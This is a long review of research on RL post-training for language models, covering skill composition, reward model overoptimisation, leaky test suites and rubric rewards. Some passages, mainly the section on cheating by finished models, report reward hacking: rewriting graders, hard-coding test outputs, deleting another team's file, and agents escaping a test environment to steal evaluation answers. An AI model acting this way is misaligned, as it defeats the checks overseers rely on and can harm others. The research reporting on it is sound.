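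The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 tries per problem. After RL it solved problems at both levels within 16 tries, although its RL training had covered only the three easier levels. The model first got better at single steps. Valid shortcuts began to spread only after about 5,000 training steps, and by about training step 12,500, shortcuts that merged successive steps had become more common than single steps. The model also reused the shortcuts it had found, so they were not just luck.

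Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but then levelled off. It tried many shortcuts too, but most broke the rules. A short calculation shows why RL was more selective. Suppose that n of the G rollouts for a problem succeed. GRPO gives each success an advantage of √((G−n)/n) and each failure an advantage of −√(n/(G−n)). If a particular kind of step appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures, the total push on it is

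√(n(G−n)) × [k⁺/n − k⁻/(G−n)].

Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts succeed, and an invalid step appears in 2 of the 4 successes and 9 of the 12 failures. The step's rate in successes minus its rate in failures is 0.50 − 0.75 = −0.25, so GRPO makes the step rarer. Imitation trains only on the successes, half of which contain the step, so the model learns to repeat it.

The shortcuts also depended on the pretraining data, emerging only if it often contained several contractions in a row. When contractions made up the same share of the data but were more scattered, RL produced far fewer shortcuts, so the model needed practice with short sequences as well as knowledge of the rules.

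This is good evidence that RL can teach a model a procedure that was practically absent before, but the token limit may make the gain look larger. The pretrained model could not fit a step-by-step solution to a hard problem into 256 tokens, however well it knew the rules. With more room, it might have solved some of those problems without any shortcut. The experiment therefore shows that the model learned a new way to reach an answer, but it is weaker evidence that RL let the model solve problems it could not have solved with more tokens.

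The team repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, a public model with 4 billion parameters, on simplifying logic circuits. They disguised the names of the logic gates and used SFT to teach the model to remove one gate at a time. RL then rewarded only correct final answers within a limit of 128 tokens. Before RL, the model rarely solved circuits that were too long to simplify one gate at a time within that limit, even in 1,024 tries. After RL, with 16 tries per circuit, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 such circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty, out of 40 at each level. All of these solutions used at least one valid shortcut.

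The model's RL problems required two shortcuts, and it applied them in all 42 test circuits where they fitted. It also used a related shortcut, which training had never required, in 7 of 9 cases. But it used the absorption law, which simplifies "(X and Y) or X" to "X", in none of 11 cases. That law has a different structure from the others, so the new skill extended only to shortcuts closely related to those the model had practised.

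### Why better steps make long chains reachable

RL can also enable a model to solve a hard problem without teaching it anything about how to combine steps, by making each step more reliable. If a solution takes n independent steps and each succeeds with probability p, the whole solution succeeds with probability pⁿ. Raising p from 0.6 to 0.95 raises the success rate of a ten-step solution from about 0.6% to about 60%.

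| Steps | Success at 0.6 per step | Success at 0.95 per step | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 95% | 1.6 times |
| 5 | 7.8% | 77% | 10 times |
| 10 | 0.6% | 60% | 99 times |
| 30 | 0.00002% | 21% | 970,000 times |

In the last row, training has only made the model more reliable at something it already did more often than not, but the result would look like a new ability in almost any test. Before training, the model would need several million tries to solve the problem once, and afterwards about five. RL can do this because it has plenty of successes on short problems to reinforce, even when the long problem produces none.

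Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested the argument on four invented systems of algebra. In one, expressions describe moves along a line and letters stand for base-7 digits, so FWD(ad) + BACK(ef) means 3 − 33, and the answer, −30, is written BACK(ec). They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with GRPO on single operations only, then tested them on problems with two to five operations.

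After RL, 22.6% of the problems that a model had previously failed in all 128 tries became solvable in at least one try in eight, and the average success rate on these newly solvable problems was about 60%. Accuracy on whole problems closely followed the product of the accuracies on their separate steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. RL also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some operations they had already mastered, because GRPO raises the average reward without protecting each skill.

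If a model fails 128 times in a row, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence only that its chance of success is below about 2.3%. Wang and colleagues use this figure as their threshold for lacking a capability. They accept that RL may add no new knowledge, but they call the result a new capability because users can now get an answer they could not get before.

In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, greater accuracy on single steps was not enough to solve longer problems. After RL on single functions, their model got about 90% of those right. If only that accuracy mattered, it should have solved about 81% of two-function problems and 73% of three-function problems. It solved under 25% of the former and almost none of the latter. The model could carry out each function but did not combine them, whereas the models in the algebra experiment could probably already break a long expression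 into steps.

A similar problem appears in mathematics. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained with RL on pairs of separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each skill but in almost all cases failed on problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, while training on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks. These results are a reason for developers to include problems with several connected steps in training.

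A model that has only learned to write longer solutions can also be mistaken for one that has learned to combine skills. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, separated the two by drawing each Countdown solution as a tree of smaller calculations. RL-trained models solved problems with tree shapes they had not met in training, which suggests that they reused the smaller calculations. The models learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) first. They remained unreliable on expressions with most of the calculation nested on the right, such as a − (b × (c + d)), even when these were no deeper than others they could solve, so length alone would not explain the difference.

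### How much pretraining has to supply

Zhang and colleagues controlled every stage of training to find out when RL adds something. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of synthetic word problems requiring 2 to 10 arithmetic operations each. They then ran RL on problems of different lengths, and counted a solution as correct only if every step and the answer were right.

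RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128 on problems of the lengths seen in pretraining. On longer problems, the result depended on how hard the RL training problems were. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve in 128 tries, raised pass@128 at those lengths and at 15 to 20 operations, by up to 42 points. The gains disappeared when the training problems were too easy or far too hard. The researchers call the useful range of difficulty the model's "edge of competence".

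This helps explain why Yue and colleagues saw no growth in coverage on public models while ProRL reported some. Ordinary mathematics and programming problems resemble much of those models' pretraining data, so RL may have little to add on them and more to add on unusual puzzles.

A second experiment varied how much of the pretraining data placed the word problems in a new setting. In pretraining, the model learned long problems in a familiar setting but saw only the simplest, two-operation problems in the new one. RL then included problems from both settings. When the new setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL failed to extend the model's skill to that setting. At 1%, RL extended it even to problems with 20 operations.

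Training on harder text late in pretraining can also prepare a model for RL. Zhang and colleagues split a fixed compute budget between RL and further next-token training on problems of 11 to 14 operations. The resulting model did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than one trained with RL alone.

### Starting from zero

Problems that a model never solves are the hardest test, because they give GRPO nothing to reinforce. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduced DELTA, a collection of such problems. One part uses Manufactoria, an old computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers turned the game into a new programming language and wrote new puzzles for it, so no model could have seen the solutions in pretraining.

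In one family of puzzles, the program must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 tries each. Given those 12,800 failures, its average chance of success per try was probably below 0.024%.

Ordinary RL, which rewarded only programs that passed every test, made no progress. Sun and colleagues then started with partial credit, rewarding each program for the share of tests it passed. Training with this reward alone also levelled off after about 100 steps, with almost no fully correct programs. But the model now occasionally produced a complete solution, and the researchers switched to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of programs were fully correct. Then accuracy jumped, and the final model solved the whole family of puzzles.

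This is the clearest case of RL taking a model from no observed success to mastery, and the model had no worked solutions to copy. But the prompt explained the language, the model already knew how to program, and partial credit gave it information that a right-or-wrong reward lacks.

The method also failed on a harder family of puzzles, where the share of tests passed rose a little but no program ever passed them all. A gradual curriculum led to success on the target family when it used closely related puzzles about matching patterns, but not when it used equally difficult puzzles about comparing numbers.

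A separate experiment tested how far such learning spreads by having the model write programs to simulate bouncing balls. After RL on six separate features, including moving boxes and gravity, the model solved 60–70% of problems that combined two of them, up from almost none. Sun and colleagues suggest that this worked better than in *OMEGA* because a programmer can often join two pieces of code without a new idea. The model still solved almost none of the problems that required a different kind of insight, such as recognising that a ball's path repeats perfectly.

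### When RL amplifies, composes or stalls

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that we can't determine what RL teaches a model without first specifying what the model can already do. The framework relies on measuring, before RL, how often the model produces a complete solution and how reliably it carries out each part separately.

If the model already produces some complete solutions, RL makes them more frequent, and most of the improvement appears when the model gets only a few tries. If the model has the required skills but rarely combines them, RL can teach it to do so, provided that it produces a complete solution often enough to earn a reward. If the model lacks some of those skills, RL stalls, and the model first needs more pretraining, SFT or examples from a teacher.

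Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F to 47210 gives 72104, and applying G to that gives 02104. Each problem used two to four operations, with at least one F and one G. The table shows pass@1 for three small models, each prepared differently, before and after the same 150 steps of GRPO.

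| What SFT taught before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 48% | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, plus 100 combined examples | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| F and G, plus 300 combined examples | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

The second row shows that RL doesn't always compose the parts it finds. All three models carried out F and G almost perfectly, yet two of them gained nothing because they never produced a complete solution for RL to reinforce. Gemma did improve. Its training logs show that it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries, which gave RL a few complete solutions to reinforce.

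The last two rows also qualify Yuan and colleagues' finding that imitation cannot teach composition. Their imitation baseline learned only from the model's own correct answers, and the model rarely got a combination right. In Qu's simpler task, 300 worked examples from an outside source raised Qwen3-1.7B from zero to 75% without RL. RL is therefore one way to learn composition, and it is most useful when good examples are not available.

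Measuring the parts separately is the weaker half of the framework. Some models that had learned only F and then saw 300 combined examples still failed at G when tested on it alone. Yet they used G correctly in some complete solutions, and RL raised their pass@1 from below 1% to between 17% and 40%. Qu concedes that measuring the parts may not predict the effect of RL any better than measuring complete solutions does. Distinguishing a missing part from a failure to combine parts still helps developers choose a remedy, because the two problems need different data.

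### Whether a combination is a new skill

Some researchers accept these results but deny that RL has taught anything new. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) studied arithmetic on 11 symbols that stand for numbers. The model had to find either the result of several operations on a starting number or the starting number that led to a given result. The researchers used SFT to train three versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, one to work forwards, one to work backwards, and one to do either at random. All three scored about 80% on short problems.

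After RL on longer problems, the version that knew both methods had learned which to use for which problem and reached at least 95%. The versions that knew only one method levelled off at about 60% and 50%, and neither invented the method it lacked. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that RL selects among known strategies and improves them. They count chaining more steps together as improvement, whereas Yuan and colleagues define a new skill as a combination of old ones that solves problems the model could not solve before.

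Much of this dispute is about the word "skill". Both groups expect RL to help a model carry out longer sequences of known steps, and neither shows RL teaching a basic operation from scratch. But a definition that excludes combinations of known steps would exclude most of what people call learning in mathematics. A student who knows the rules of algebra and learns to complete the square has combined familiar steps, and teachers would still say the student had learned something. By that standard, the circuit shortcuts and the Manufactoria programs count as new skills.

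Making single steps more accurate is harder to classify as teaching a new skill. The model could already do every step the long solution requires, and only its error rate has changed. Users gain a new ability, but it is reasonable to say the model has become better at an old skill.

### Whether small models represent large ones

These experiments give clear results because they use conditions that do not hold for large models. Each task has a few cleanly separated parts, and a program can check every answer. Most of the models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and some have 100 million or less. In a real proof, several methods may work, and it is often unclear where one skill ends and another begins. Yuan and colleagues list the use of synthetic tasks as a limitation of their study.

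*Composition-RL* (2026) provides the best evidence at a larger scale, using models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. It trains them on pairs of mathematics problems, joined so that the answer to the first becomes part of the second. The table compares RL on ordinary problems with RL on these pairs, using test questions that join three problems.

| Model size (parameters) | RL on ordinary problems | RL on joined problems |
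|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

Training on two connected problems helped models solve three connected problems, as it did with string functions, and the effect was still large at 30 billion parameters. But these models had unknown pretraining data and could already solve many of the test questions, so the experiment cannot show that the skill was new.

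At any model size, GRPO should still need some successes to learn from, and errors should still build up over long chains. But the boundaries between Qu's three cases will move as models grow. A larger model has more of the parts, so it should stall less often for lack of them. Its training data also contains many more worked solutions, so more of its gains on familiar tests may be amplification. Composition should matter most on problems that no one has written up. On those problems, researchers also find it hardest to tell what the model could do before RL.

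### Verdict

The claim held in part. No experiment here shows RL with a right-or-wrong reward teaching a model a basic operation it lacked, and models that lacked a needed operation usually made no progress. But RL did teach models to combine known operations in ways they had almost never managed before, and the combinations worked on new problems and sometimes on a different task. These combinations are skills in the ordinary sense of the word, so in that sense the claim was wrong. It remains unsettled how much of the improvement in large reasoning models comes from new combinations, because finding out would require a full record of what the models learned in pretraining.

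## The claim that strong RL needs a true reward

In the experiments on invented tasks, a program could check exactly which answers were right. Karpathy argued in August 2024 that RL on language models was weak because it usually lacked such a reward. He said that RLHF rewarded answers that looked good to people, and that a developer who could reward success itself could train for much longer and gain much more. If that is right, RL against a model of human preferences should go wrong early, while RL against a true reward should keep improving the model. Karpathy also described the reward in games like Go as impossible to game, but the evidence suggests that rewards for mathematics and code can be gamed.

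### AlphaGo with human raters

In *RLHF is just barely RL*, Karpathy imagined training AlphaGo the way companies train chatbots. The real AlphaGo played games and learned from whether it won. In the imagined version, people look at two board positions at a time and pick the one they like better. A reward model learns to imitate this "vibe check", as Karpathy called it, from about 100,000 comparisons. RL then searches for moves that lead to positions the reward model scores highly.

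Karpathy gave two reasons why this would fail. First, a position that looks good to people may not be a winning one. Second, and much worse in Karpathy's view, the reward model is itself a large neural network and is reliable only on positions like those in its training data. Some bad positions unlike those will get very high scores by chance, and RL will find them because it searches for high scores. With a chatbot, the search may end in a model that answers many prompts with "The the the the the the". Developers can add such answers to the reward model's training data, but the next run will produce different ones, so they have to stop RLHF after a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

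Karpathy still thought RLHF was worth doing, because people can give better guidance by choosing between answers than by writing them, as SFT requires. Most people would struggle to write a good poem about paperclips but can pick the best of several. But he wrote that nobody had yet convincingly run "actual" RL on a language model in an open domain and at scale, and that if someone did, the model would have a real chance of beating humans at open-ended problem solving.

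OpenAI announced o1 about five weeks later. The model's largest gains were in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, as Karpathy's argument would suggest. But OpenAI did not publish the rewards it used, so o1 is weaker evidence than the models whose training methods are public.

### Over-optimising a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) had already measured the effect that Karpathy described, on models from the GPT-3 era. Human judgements are expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as true. This "gold" model compared pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained to imitate its choices. The researchers then trained a language model against one of the smaller reward models and tracked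 the scores that both it and the gold model gave to the language model's answers.

The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, reached a peak and fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

α describes how much true quality each unit of d brings at first, and β describes how quickly that benefit shrinks as d grows. The score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals β × d. All the improvement is gone at d = exp(α/β), where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

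For example, with made-up values of 1 for α and 0.4 for β, the score peaks at 1.8, at a KL divergence of 20. If β is 0.3 instead, the score peaks at 3.1, at a divergence of 106. A moderately better reward model can therefore support much more training. In the experiments, α was almost the same for reward models of every size, but β was lower for larger ones. Training reward models on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance.

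The fall after the peak bears on which of Karpathy's two reasons matters more. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality of an answer plus random, normally distributed noise. Choosing answers with high scores then partly selects for noise, and the expected gain in true quality is only a fraction of the gain in score:

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise).

If the variances are equal, half of the gain is real. With simple noise, true quality never falls however hard the developer optimises, so Gao and colleagues concluded that such noise could not explain their curves. Optimising against a merely imprecise reward model wastes effort, but only something like the misleading high scores Karpathy described makes a model worse.

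A KL penalty did not solve the problem. In these runs it made training settle at an earlier point on the same curve, much as stopping early would have, though the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

A newer study suggests that collecting more human judgements would help only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved, for a simplified model of the process, that the achievable gain grows roughly as

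√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation cannot bring more true quality, because the comparisons don't contain enough information about which answers are best. Raising M from a thousand to a million increases the ceiling by only 41%. The formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, in which a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the true scores.

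This supports Karpathy's doubts about patching a reward model with more examples. But Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers instead of running RL, and both studies used a neural network in place of people. The studies show the general pattern of the problem, but not how many steps it would take before real users started to dislike a chatbot's answers.

### Two kinds of reward in DeepSeek-R1

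*DeepSeek-R1* comes closest to a full-scale test, because DeepSeek used both kinds of reward on models from the same base. R1-Zero was still improving late in its 10,400 steps on rule-based rewards. In R1's final RL stage, DeepSeek used preference rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that more steps with them could lead to reward hacking. R1-Zero trained on rule-based rewards for 26 times as many steps, and the 400 steps are within the range Karpathy had given for RLHF.

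DeepSeek had taken some care over its preference rewards. To train the reward model for helpfulness, it had DeepSeek-V3 compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, four times per pair with the answers in random order, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. It also made sure winning and losing answers were similar in length, so that the reward model would not simply favour long ones. It trained a second reward model, for safety, on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe.

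The helpfulness reward model could still be exploited. In a supplement on reward hacking, DeepSeek plots a training run in which the reward trends upwards while the trained model's performance on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, declines. The released R1 did not show this decline, which suggests that DeepSeek stopped training in time.

R1-Zero and R1 differed in more than their rewards, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the reward. R1-Zero started from a base model, whereas R1's final stage started from a model that had already been through SFT and RL. In that stage, preference rewards applied to general requests and rule-based rewards to reasoning problems, and the rule-based rewards continued through the last 400 steps. DeepSeek also sampled less randomly in that stage. It published neither a 10,000-step run on preference rewards nor a test of whether people liked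 the answers less as the reward rose.

Worse programming is also an ambiguous sign of reward hacking, because a model might lose some programming skill when training for something else changes weights that both depend on. To stop R1 from mixing languages, DeepSeek rewarded the share of words in the correct language, and in a test on a smaller model this slightly lowered coding performance. That was a trade-off rather than reward hacking, since the model did become more consistent in its language. The decline under the helpfulness reward may partly be a similar trade-off. A better test would train two copies of a model on the same mathematics questions, one with an answer checker and the other with a preference model, and score both with the checker.

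DeepSeek's failed experiments include a closer comparison. DeepSeek tried process reward models, neural networks that score each step of a solution, on reasoning tasks. It concluded that they inevitably lead to reward hacking and that retraining them takes additional resources. This comparison at least removes the difference in subject matter, since the reward was for reasoning in both cases.

A neural network can still give a reliable reward if it compares an answer with a known result instead of forming a general impression of its quality. DeepSeek found that fixed rules held up well against reward hacking, as did a language model that judged whether an answer matched a known correct one. The language model worked best when the correct answer was a phrase or a single sentence, and the method did not extend well to essays and other open-ended work. DeepSeek also left proofs out of R1's mathematics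 training because it's hard to determine whether they are correct.

### What a checking program rewards

The rules of Go define winning, so a program that maximises its wins does exactly what its designers wanted. Developers want code that works on every input, but unit tests check only some inputs, so code that passes them may still fail on others.

Models can exploit the gap by writing code that doesn't do the task but still earns a reward computed exactly as designed. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, a study of RL with weak tests, lists cases from earlier research in which models stored the expected results for known tests, rewrote the grading program, or returned an object that counts as equal to anything. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes checkers that run only the tests the model can see, or that accept printed output as proof that a program works.

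Tests that catch wrong solutions take work to build. For contest problems whose official tests were not public, DeepSeek had a language model write programs that generate test inputs. DeepSeek then used people's correct solutions to remove faulty tests, and kept sets of tests that caught incorrect solutions. Many public test collections are less thorough. An audit of two of them, cited in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found that the tests for at least a quarter of the tasks examined accepted one or more wrong solutions.

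GRPO's formula shows that accepting wrong answers should do more harm than rejecting right ones. Suppose a model writes 16 programs for a task and 4 are correct. The table gives the advantage for each kind of program.

| Checker | Correct, accepted | Correct, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | +1.73 | – | – | −0.58 |
| Accepts two wrong programs | +1.29 | – | +1.29 | −0.77 |
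| Rejects two correct programs | +2.65 | −0.38 | – | −0.38 |

If a checker rejects two of the four correct programs, the training signal is weaker, but it still clearly reinforces the correct programs as a group and discourages every wrong one. Training reinforces two wrong programs exactly as strongly as the correct ones if the checker accepts them.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) found this asymmetry in practice. It used tasks where a program can determine both the right decision and the right reasons for it, so the researchers could corrupt the reward in controlled ways and still check the results against the correct answers. In models with 4 billion parameters, damage rose 2.3 times as steeply with errors that made the checker too lenient as with errors that made it too strict. The reward also needed to be more than accurate, because a reward for the decision alone reached its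 maximum within a few steps and then gave the model little to learn from.

### Training on weak tests

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested what happens when reward errors come from an ordinary set of tests and are not planted deliberately. The tasks were 250 short Python exercises from MBPP, a public collection with about three tests per task. Other researchers had later generated about 105 more tests for each task. Zhang used GRPO to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters, with the original tests as the reward in half the runs and the larger set in the other half. Everything else was identical, and each version ran five times for 400 steps.

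The original tests often rewarded wrong code. Zhang examined all 2,821 cases in which a program passed them but failed the larger set, and confirmed that about 48% of these programs had real bugs. The figures were 45% and 63% in two other model families. A weak test accepts the same wrong program every time, so these errors don't average out over training as random noise in the reward tends to.

Yet the weak tests did little measurable harm. They inflated the reward by 8.4 points during training, but on new tasks the model trained on them finished only 0.2 points behind the one trained on the larger set. Zhang's analysis, which was fixed in advance, ruled out a difference of more than about 0.75 points with 95% confidence. The rate of wrongly rewarded programs stayed level from the first steps, even when training was continued to twice the length. The untrained model made the same mistakes,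 and a close look at the largest group found 55 different wrong programs and no sign of deliberate cheating.

Reweighting may explain why the bugs did not take over. Under ideal KL-penalised training, two answers with the same reward keep the same ratio of probabilities, so a lenient checker gives a bug no advantage over correct code. A bug in one exercise is also of little use in the next, whereas a trick that fools the grader on every task is reinforced each time. Zhang did not test this explanation, but notes that exploitation often grows during training in studies of other kinds of flawed reward. The models and programs were small, so the result is poor evidence about a large model that can read and edit its own test files.

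Flaws in a checking program are at least easier to find than flaws in a reward model. Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. This audit predicted which tasks would produce wrong rewards during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* proposes attacking the checker with bad answers before training starts. A developer who finds a gap in a set of tests can often fix it by adding a test. Reward models are much harder to repair, as Karpathy had pointed out.

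### Cheating by finished models

Large models do look for shortcuts on automatically scored tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) notes that METR, which evaluates AI systems, observed reward hacking by OpenAI's o3. *BAITBENCH* (2026) describes machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts. Its judges classed 57.1% of runs by seven leading AI agents as reward hacking. Prompts that stressed the need for valid results lowered this by only 6.2 percentage points, and the agents often submitted solutions they had identified as invalid.

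The most recent comparison is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up launched in December 2026. It covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal (2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*), cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. One agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file another team was still using.

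| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude and Grok come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). It also describes a July 2026 incident in which a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to steal the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. The evaluation had correct answers and a reliable way to score responses.

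None of these results shows that RL caused the cheating. The tracker tests finished models, which differ in their pretraining, their SFT data, their rewards and whatever their developers did to discourage cheating. In experiments with six leading models, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that an agent's situation also matters a great deal. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, and 94% did after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. On a new problem, 70% of agents that had seen such a cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. The models' weights stayed the same, so the differences came from what the agents had read.

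Some evidence suggests that training can make cheating a habit. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. If so, a flawed checker can cause worse problems than a few wrong programs. In the tracker, the worst model's cheating rate is almost 80 times the best model's, which suggests that developers can keep cheating rare.

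### Verdicts

The claim that strong RL needs a better reward than a model of human preferences held for mathematics and programming. Reward models became unreliable under heavy optimisation in controlled experiments, and DeepSeek limited its use of them to 400 steps for that reason. Rule-based rewards supported a run of more than 10,000 steps. Nobody has yet published a matched comparison measuring the advantage at full scale. DeepSeek's success with a language model and a reference answer shows that the better reward doesn't have to be perfect or come from a simple program.

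The idea that a true reward cannot be gamed still holds for closed games like Go, the only cases Karpathy applied it to, but it failed elsewhere. Tests for code accept wrong programs, and capable agents sometimes tamper with the scoring itself. It is still unclear how much this harms training. Weak tests did almost no measurable damage to small models on short exercises, and the results for large models do not separate the effects of RL from those of everything else their developers did.

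## The claim that further progress needs environments and rewards for open-ended work

Work in mathematics and code can be checked automatically, though imperfectly, but most other work can't. Karpathy expected the next large step to come from rewarding open-ended work, and thought a model trained this way could beat people at it. He later called for interactive environments too, in which a model acts and sees the consequences. According to The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning"*, he thought the main difficulty was building a large and varied enough set of them. These ideas contain three predictions, each of which could be right or wrong independently: that large gains require an environment to act in, that open-ended tasks lack a usable reward, and that solving this would let models beat people at open-ended problems.

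### Large gains without an environment

In RL terminology, a mathematics question with an answer checker is an environment, but Karpathy meant something like a web browser, where the result of one action affects the next. R1-Zero trained without that kind of environment, yet its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The released R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator. OpenAI's largest reported gains for o1 were also on self-contained exam questions.

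However, R1 improved least in software engineering, where an environment would have helped most. DeepSeek did little RL on software engineering tasks because evaluating each attempt took too long, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports no huge improvement over DeepSeek-V3 on them. The large gains in mathematics did not need an environment, but gains in other kinds of work may need one.

### Counting tries and searches

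In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) varied both how many times a model with tools could try a problem and how many actions it could take in each try. Their measure, PASS@(k,T), is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds when each try allows at most T rounds of using a tool and reading the result. With T at zero, the model has to answer from memory, and the measure becomes ordinary pass@k. With larger values of T, the model can use what it finds in one search to choose the next. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, it can look up the film, read the director's name, and then search for that name.

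The researchers started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and gave it a search tool that returned the best match among ten paragraphs. They trained one copy with GRPO on 200 questions, with a reward of 1 for the exact answer. They trained another with SFT on one expert search transcript for each of the same questions. The table shows how many of 100 test problems each model solved at least once in 64 tries, with up to five rounds of searching where the tool was available.

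| Test problems | Starting model | After SFT | After RL | Gained by RL | Lost by RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search tool | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On the questions with dependent searches, the RL-trained model solved 33.5% with one try, slightly fewer than the starting model's 36.3%. It overtook the starting model at about four tries, and at 64 tries it solved 81% to the starting model's 77%. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite pattern in single-turn mathematics, where base models caught up as the number of tries rose. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL widens the range of problems an agent can solve when a task requires it to chain searches.

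The numbers are too small to support this conclusion firmly. If each of the six changed problems were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, RL would gain at least five of them about one time in nine. Adding the questions with independent searches gives ten gains and two losses, and a split that favourable would occur by chance only about one time in 50. But both kinds of question showed the same gain, so this effect is not specific to dependent searches. A checkpoint from 150 steps before the end of training solved only 78 of the questions with dependent searches.

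Zhai and colleagues' definition of expansion requires that the starting model could never solve the problem, however many tries it had. Sixty-four tries are also too few to show this, because a model with a 1% chance of success per try fails all 64 about half the time.

The comparison with SFT is stronger. On the questions with dependent searches, the RL-trained model solved nine that the SFT model missed, and the reverse happened only once. SFT had made the model's searches repetitive. In 64 tries at a question, the SFT model produced an average of 15 different search sequences, compared with 40 for the starting model and 46 for the RL-trained one. Earlier experiments found that SFT on varied solutions can increase coverage, so the problem here may have been training on only one transcript per question.

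RL does not seem to have taught the model to make longer chains of searches, because the trained model's scores levelled off after about two rounds, as the starting model's did. In the five problems that the trained model newly solved, the starting model had found a useful first paragraph but failed to use it properly in the next search. The researchers describe the change as reweighting towards strategies that the starting model already had.

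Access to the search tool mattered far more than training with it. Before RL, the model solved 3 of the 100 questions that required dependent searches when it could not search, and 77 when it could search up to five times. RL raised the score with searching to 81. One small model searching ten paragraphs is poor evidence about agents that work for hours in a large program, but the result shows why developers should separate the benefit of having an environment from the benefit of training in it.

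### Turning a judgement into a checklist

*DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that a dependable reward is hard to construct for open-ended tasks such as writing, and that RL without one remained an open challenge. For such tasks, DeepSeek relied on human-annotated examples and ran RL only briefly. OpenAI's o1 had a similar weakness. OpenAI reports that people preferred o1-preview's answers to GPT-4o's by a large margin for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but did not prefer them for some language tasks.

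One way to build a reward for such tasks is to break a vague judgement into specific questions. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, did this for medicine and science. A strong language model first read a question and a reference answer, then wrote a rubric, a list of 7 to 20 criteria for a good answer. It labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. During RL, the model in training wrote 16 answers to each question, and a second language model, the judge, decided which criteria each answer met. With w_j as the weight of criterion j, and c_j equal to 1 if the answer met it and 0 otherwise, the reward was

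r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j.

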